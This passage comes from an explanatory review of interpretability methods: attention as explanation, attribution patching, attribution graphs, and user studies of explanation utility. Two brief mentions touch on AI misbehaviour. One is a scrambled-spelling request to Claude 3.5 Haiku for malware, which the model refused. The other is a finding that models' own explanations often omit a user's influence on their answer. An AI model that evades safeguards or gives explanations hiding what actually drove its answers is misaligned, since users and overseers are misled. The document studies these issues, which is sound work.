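The network trained to have different attention weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews as well as the original did, although its weights were poor guides to which individual words mattered. This is possible because a recurrent network mixes information between positions. The hidden state at "was" can include information from "waste", so a network that attends to "was" can still detect the negative sentiment. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation. When they used a simpler network that does not mix positions before the attention step, the correlation between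 attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Each layer of a transformer mixes information across positions, so after the first layer each position holds a mixture of several words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, therefore criticise diagrams that present attention as links between words. They found that in BERT a word's share in its own position falls with depth, although it usually remains the largest single contributor. A heatmap of attention in a late layer therefore shows only roughly which input words the attention draws on.

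Brunner and colleagues also prove that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. For example, if three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In a transformer, each position has a list of numbers (64 per attention head in BERT), and different weights can generally give the same average when the text has at least two more tokens than the list has numbers. Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. In BERT's middle layers, this eliminated a striking peak of attention on the token that marks the end of a sentence.

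The proof shows that the size of a weight can be partly irrelevant to the result, even though the network did compute that weight. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe attention as showing where information may travel, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it.

### Scores for internal units

The methods for scoring words and pixels can also score units inside a network. Neuron conductance does this with integrated gradients. It uses the same path from baseline to input but counts only the change in output that passes through one hidden unit h:

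conductance of h = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα.

In the first network for min(x₁, x₂), the hidden unit h rises from 0 to 1 along the path to (2, 1), and the output falls by 1 for each unit increase in h, so the conductance of h is −1. The direct connection from x₁ contributes +2, and the two contributions sum to the output, 1. In the second network, the hidden unit stays at 0 and its conductance is 0. Conductance therefore distinguishes the two networks, but the score of −1 does not show that the hidden unit in the first network computes how much x₁ exceeds x₂.

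Activation patching starts from two inputs instead of a path. An analyst runs the network on both, copies one unit's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. Each unit needs a separate run, which is slow for a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once, with one run on each input and one backward pass:

estimated change = (activation in the second run − activation in the first run) × ∂F/∂a,

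where ∂F/∂a is the slope of the output with respect to the unit's activation a in the first run.

In the first min network, with (2, 1) as the first input and (5, 1) as the second, the hidden unit is 1 in the first run and 4 in the second. The slope is −1, so the estimated change in output is (4 − 1) × (−1) = −3. Actual patching also changes the output by −3, from 2 − 1 = 1 to 2 − 4 = −2.

Suppose the network applies one more ReLU to its output. This doesn't change the output for positive inputs, because the smaller of two positive numbers is positive. The estimate is still −3, but the patched output is now ReLU(−2) = 0, so the real change is −1. The estimate fails for the same reason that gradient times input fails when an output saturates.

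The network would also never reach the patched state by itself with positive inputs, because when x₁ = 2, the hidden unit can equal 4 only if x₂ = −2. Patching can create out-of-distribution states inside a network, much as deleting words creates out-of-distribution texts.

### Attribution graphs

Neurons are often hard to use in explanations because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the part of each transformer layer that processes each position separately. The transcoder has up to 30 million internal features, of which only a few hundred are active at any one token. People label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

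An attribution graph shows how the active internal features influence one another and the output on one prompt. The strength of the link from internal feature s to internal feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of the direct routes from s to t. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, the link is 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values for that prompt, as one of the LRP rules for transformers does. All direct effects are then linear, and the links into t add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of links, so the software removes the weaker parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the internal features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

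The imitation is imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make every activation and output match exactly. They acknowledge that because the corrections guarantee this match, it does not prove the mechanisms are the same. The correction terms appear in the graph as contributions with no cause shown. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, these terms made up almost all of the graph at the scrambled words, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

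Holding attention fixed also leaves out why the model attends where it does. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

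Methods that look inside a network thus make some of the same kinds of assumptions as input attributions:

| Method | Compared with | Approximation | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | A baseline input | Sums slopes at points on a path | Neurons |
| Attribution patching | A second input | Slope stays constant over the whole change | Any component |
| Attribution graphs | An activation of zero | Attention and normalisation stay fixed | Learned internal features |

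The choice of units affects what an analyst can find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no internal feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced more specialised internal features. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, which introduces human judgement into the graph. Labels can also be wrong. The researchers at first thought the "6 plus 9" internal feature detected sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples.

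### What interventions add

An attribution graph describes the network that imitates the original model, so its links are hypotheses about the original. To test them, researchers change internal features in the original model and observe the effects.

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, which the model completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the internal features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, which input scores for "Dallas" and "capital" could not have provided.

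Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the procedure fixes the activations in the layers where the researchers intervene, which makes certain effects match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. In a broader test, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature on the second, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse over many layers.

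An intervention can show that a unit matters without showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. In the first min network, setting the hidden unit to 0 changes the output at (2, 1) from 1 to 2. The unit could be computing x₁ − x₂, x₁/2 or a constant 1, since all three equal 1 at this input. A second experiment at (5, 1) can distinguish them, because there they equal 4, 2.5 and 1. Hu and colleagues recommend designing interventions around predictions on which the competing accounts disagree.

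The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later parts of a network partly compensated after researchers switched off attention heads. They add that activation patching results can depend on how the analyst alters the input and measures the output. Under Yetman's conditions, a representation must help cause behaviour, which interventions can test directly. It must also carry and exploit information about the right thing, which takes experiments on many inputs to test.

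### Whether users need the mechanism

Two surveys from 2026 describe a limited role for input attribution. Barez and colleagues consider it useful for deciding which cases need a closer look, finding bugs and doing a first audit, but insufficient for explaining the internal computation. They consider mechanistic analysis necessary, for example, to verify that a model lacks some capability or to provide guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. Sawant and Krejčí similarly write that LIME, SHAP and saliency maps explain sensitivity to the input, not the mechanism behind an answer.

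Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic analysis as slow, expensive and often incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

In defence of input attribution, many users have no question about mechanism. A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision, which Karimi treats as a separate question from how a model's internal parts work. The two min networks would be interchangeable for such a person, because every change to the input has the same effect on both. (Karimi himself argues that both questions need a causal model, so he does not offer this as a defence of current attribution methods.)

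The defence works as long as the conclusions are about the network's behaviour, but it is easy to draw conclusions about its internal computation without noticing. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive scores and the interiors negative ones, and they concluded that the network "focusses on the boundary of the lesion". The scores support this conclusion if it means that the pixels at the edges raised the output relative to a black image. Showing that the network has an internal feature for the edges of lesions would require finding that feature and changing it.

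## What people do with these explanations

An explanation can be faithful and convincing but not useful. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, as a third property alongside faithfulness and plausibility. Researchers test utility by measuring how well people do a task with and without the explanation.

### Predicting the model's output

One use of these explanations is to predict what a model will do with a given input. A model is simulatable if people can do this, and an explanation helps to the extent that it makes their predictions more accurate. This tests the change claim through people's predictions, so a faithful explanation can fail the test if people misunderstand it.

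*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two versions of the task. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

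Hase and Bansal never explained the prediction that participants had to guess, because a LIME explanation practically reveals the answer. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a test that lacked this precaution and used a trained software agent instead of people. After 16 training examples, the agent was right 94.2% of the time with LIME and 82.3% without an explanation, but some of the improvement may come from explanations that revealed the answer.

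In Hase and Bansal's study, 32 undergraduates gave 2,166 responses about five kinds of explanation. One network judged film reviews, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. On the census records, LIME raised participants' accuracy in predicting the network's output by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a margin of error of 8.83 points. On the film reviews, it raised their accuracy by 0.99 points, with a margin of error of 9.58.

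LIME on census records was the only clear success among the ten combinations of explanation and data. Even if none of the explanations helped, ten independent comparisons would produce a result this strong about 13% of the time. The margins of error are also wide, so the study could have missed moderate benefits from the other methods.

In one example, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction became negative. LIME had given every word it listed a weight below 0.04, so the explanation gave no sign that these edits would matter. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants saw an explanation.

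Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better with explanations they rated more highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. These ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps.

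### Language models as predictors

Some recent studies use language models in place of people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared feature attributions with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A removal method related to SHAP found the most important sentence and word for each answer, and a template turned them into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without the explanation of the first answer.

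These are the gains, in percentage points, in how often it predicted exactly the right answer across 1,204 pairs of questions:

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Both | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The same evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
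| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The gains for whole sentences are hard to interpret. The published prompts include the two questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence may help GPT-5-mini simply by supplying facts. For Llama, a random sentence raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence mattered, but the top-ranked sentence may also contain more useful facts. Naming the most important word as well as the sentence nearly halved Llama's gain, which is odd because the predictor had lost no information. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead, the gain from Llama's top sentence was only 3.9 points, while the gain from its written reasoning was still 17.9.

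Llama's written reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain from written reasoning comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model that wrote it. They leave open how closely a language model's predictions match what people would predict.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided some of these problems by using short descriptions of people or situations that contained all the relevant facts. The second description in each pair differed from the first in at most two details, such as a patient's age. They divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

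normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. For 18 language models, each model's own explanations produced gains of 11–37%. They helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer.

However, in 5–15% of cases all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening, but when the sexes were reversed it chose to swerve. These results are compatible with the finding that models' explanations rarely mention relying on a user's suggestion, because an explanation can describe a model's general criteria well and still omit a particular influence.

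### Judging whether the model is right

People often need to decide whether to accept a model's answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people decide. They showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

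One of the heatmaps came from a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. These are the average accuracies:

| Shown with the label and confidence | General categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from a removal method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from the object program | 72.1% | 61.7% |
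| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For general categories, people judged whether the classifier's label was right about as well with a heatmap made without using the classifier as with one that explained its prediction. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Similar training images are better evidence about the label. If the classifier labels a bird a lorikeet, for example, people can compare its colours with those in photographs of real lorikeets.

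The mix of photographs was unusual, with a third labelled correctly, a third labelled wrongly, and a third slightly altered to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group judging dog photographs. When the researchers left out the altered photographs and reweighted the rest to match the original collections, heatmaps appeared more helpful for general categories. The classifier alone, with only its confident answers accepted, reached 80.8% accuracy, and people with heatmaps did 6–8 points better. People shown only the classifier's confidence did 4 points better than the classifier alone, so the heatmaps accounted for about half of the improvement, although this comparison included the heatmap that ignored the classifier. For dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone, while people shown similar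 images did slightly better.

Developers often grade heatmaps by whether they fall on the object that people outlined. For the two methods that explained the classifier, the correlation between these grades and people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22. In a smaller test, 11 machine learning researchers were also more accurate with similar images (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%).

### Clinicians and a biased model

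Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The clinicians used case descriptions that included chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had respiratory failure. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), each clinician assessed two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions, three of them from deliberately biased models. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps for the predictions.

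One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmaps therefore correctly indicated to clinicians that something was wrong with the model.

Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmap explanations and 4.4 points with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without the explanations and 9.1 points with them. Healthcare Dive reports that the explanations did not significantly help clinicians who saw the biased predictions.

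A heatmap on an X-ray shows where the model found something, but not what it found. To correct for this bias, a clinician had to see that the heatmap highlighted the vertebrae, infer that the model was estimating age, and then discount its prediction. A sentence saying that the model relied on age might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

Heatmaps also seem to add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of clinical research, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could have contributed to it, since the surgeons always saw the maps last.

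### Trust without better decisions

If an explanation makes people accept more of a model's answers, they will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a user accepts 70 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The user also rejects the other 12 wrong answers, so 70 + 12 = 82 decisions are correct. With explanations, the user accepts 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and rejects the other 6 wrong answers, so 76 + 6 = 82 decisions are correct. The user accepts 90 answers instead of 78 but makes the same number of correct decisions.

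The numbers are invented, but Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations did tend to accept more of the classifier's labels, except for the group whose heatmap did not depend on the classifier, who tended to reject more. In an earlier study that used text, Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

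Measures of trust do not detect this problem. The clinical review mentions a survey of 97 clinicians who rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and understandability, but a survey cannot show whether Grad-CAM would improve their diagnoses. Greater trust is useful only if people were rejecting too many of the model's correct answers or can tell which answers to trust.

### When explanations disagree

People who apply two attribution methods to the same prediction often get two different rankings of the features. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. They compared six methods on four benchmarks and, as Sarpong and Commey report, found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that are widely treated as interchangeable. If two methods rank three features and disagree only on the order of the top two, their rank correlation is 0.5.

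Krishna and colleagues also interviewed data scientists, who said they often met such disagreements in their work. *XALIGN* (2026) notes that the data scientists had no streamlined way to understand the differences. They often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb to choose an explanation.

Many of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do for "not good", so they are not errors. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when methods use the same baseline, way of removing features and other settings. For example, if integrated gradients gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings, the method is unstable. They advise analysts to check first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

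*GRANITE* (2026) describes a way to reduce disagreement between explanation methods that comes from interactions or correlated features. It divides the possible inputs into regions where these have little influence and explains each region separately. In the toy model, one could separate texts with "not" from texts without it. Adding "good" always lowers the output by 2 in the first group and raises it by 2 in the second, so there is no longer a joint effect for the methods to divide differently. This is more informative than averaging the conflicting scores, which would hide why they conflict.

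Explanations can also differ because the models do, as the rankings from retrained models showed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features was different, and in 8.0% all three were. A fairness audit could therefore find that sex was one of the main reasons for a decision under one model but not under another that made the same decision.

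### What researchers and practitioners report

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had explained models after training them. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, used by 70.6% of them, but they named 16 attribution techniques. The most common reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) and that it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% cited rigorous research.

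Of the respondents, 44.1% said they had checked whether their explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. A quantitative measure was used by 35.3%, and 11.8% ran a user study. In total, 23.5% had done no check: 14.7% assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and 8.8% were not sure.

Most respondents nevertheless found the methods useful, with 44.1% saying they had helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. Only one person said they had not helped at all. These opinions deserve some weight because the respondents were describing real projects. They also often wanted to understand data or debug a model, and the experiments on accepting predictions did not test those uses. But people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. The sample is also so small that each person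 accounts for about 3 percentage points, and 70.6% of respondents worked in academia.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% reported a test of faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The papers covered all kinds of explanation, and about 18% were mainly about feature attribution. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers, and its answers agreed with the researchers' own in 22 of 25 checks. So few checks give only limited support for a figure as low as 11%. The researchers add that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not include.

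### Faults that attributions helped to find

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a well-known success for heatmaps. The heatmaps showed that an image classifier was using a copyright tag to recognise horses. The tag appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The researchers confirmed the classifier's reliance on the tag by editing photographs. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its photograph, and it called a car a horse when they added the tag to a picture of the car.

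Attributions can also help people search for errors. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect when a story continuation described someone being injured, and paid people to write continuations with injuries that it would miss. Their tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. On average, people needed 13 minutes to find an error with the tool and 20 minutes without it. After further training made the classifier more robust, they needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. Because the tool both highlighted words and suggested replacements, it is unclear how much the highlighting alone helped.

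Casper argues that people could learn what attributions teach them by studying how a model handles test examples and noting which features go with which behaviour. He says he knows of only one case, the work of Ziegler and colleagues, in which attributions taught people something new about a model.

His argument is plausible for the horse classifier. Someone who sorted the photographs by the classifier's score might have noticed the tags and could then have tested them in the same way. But a small tag in the corner is easy to overlook among hundreds of pictures, and a heatmap draws attention to it. Nobody can say how much time the heatmaps saved without an experiment that gives one group heatmaps and another only the sorted photographs. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with similar training images comes close, but their participants judged single labels rather than looking for a fault that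 affected many predictions.

The argument is weaker for Ziegler and colleagues' search, because the people were writing new texts to find errors that the existing examples might not contain. A fairer alternative would be software that tries many replacements for each word and reruns the classifier. This doesn't require attribution, though attribution scores could reduce the number of runs by showing which words to try first.
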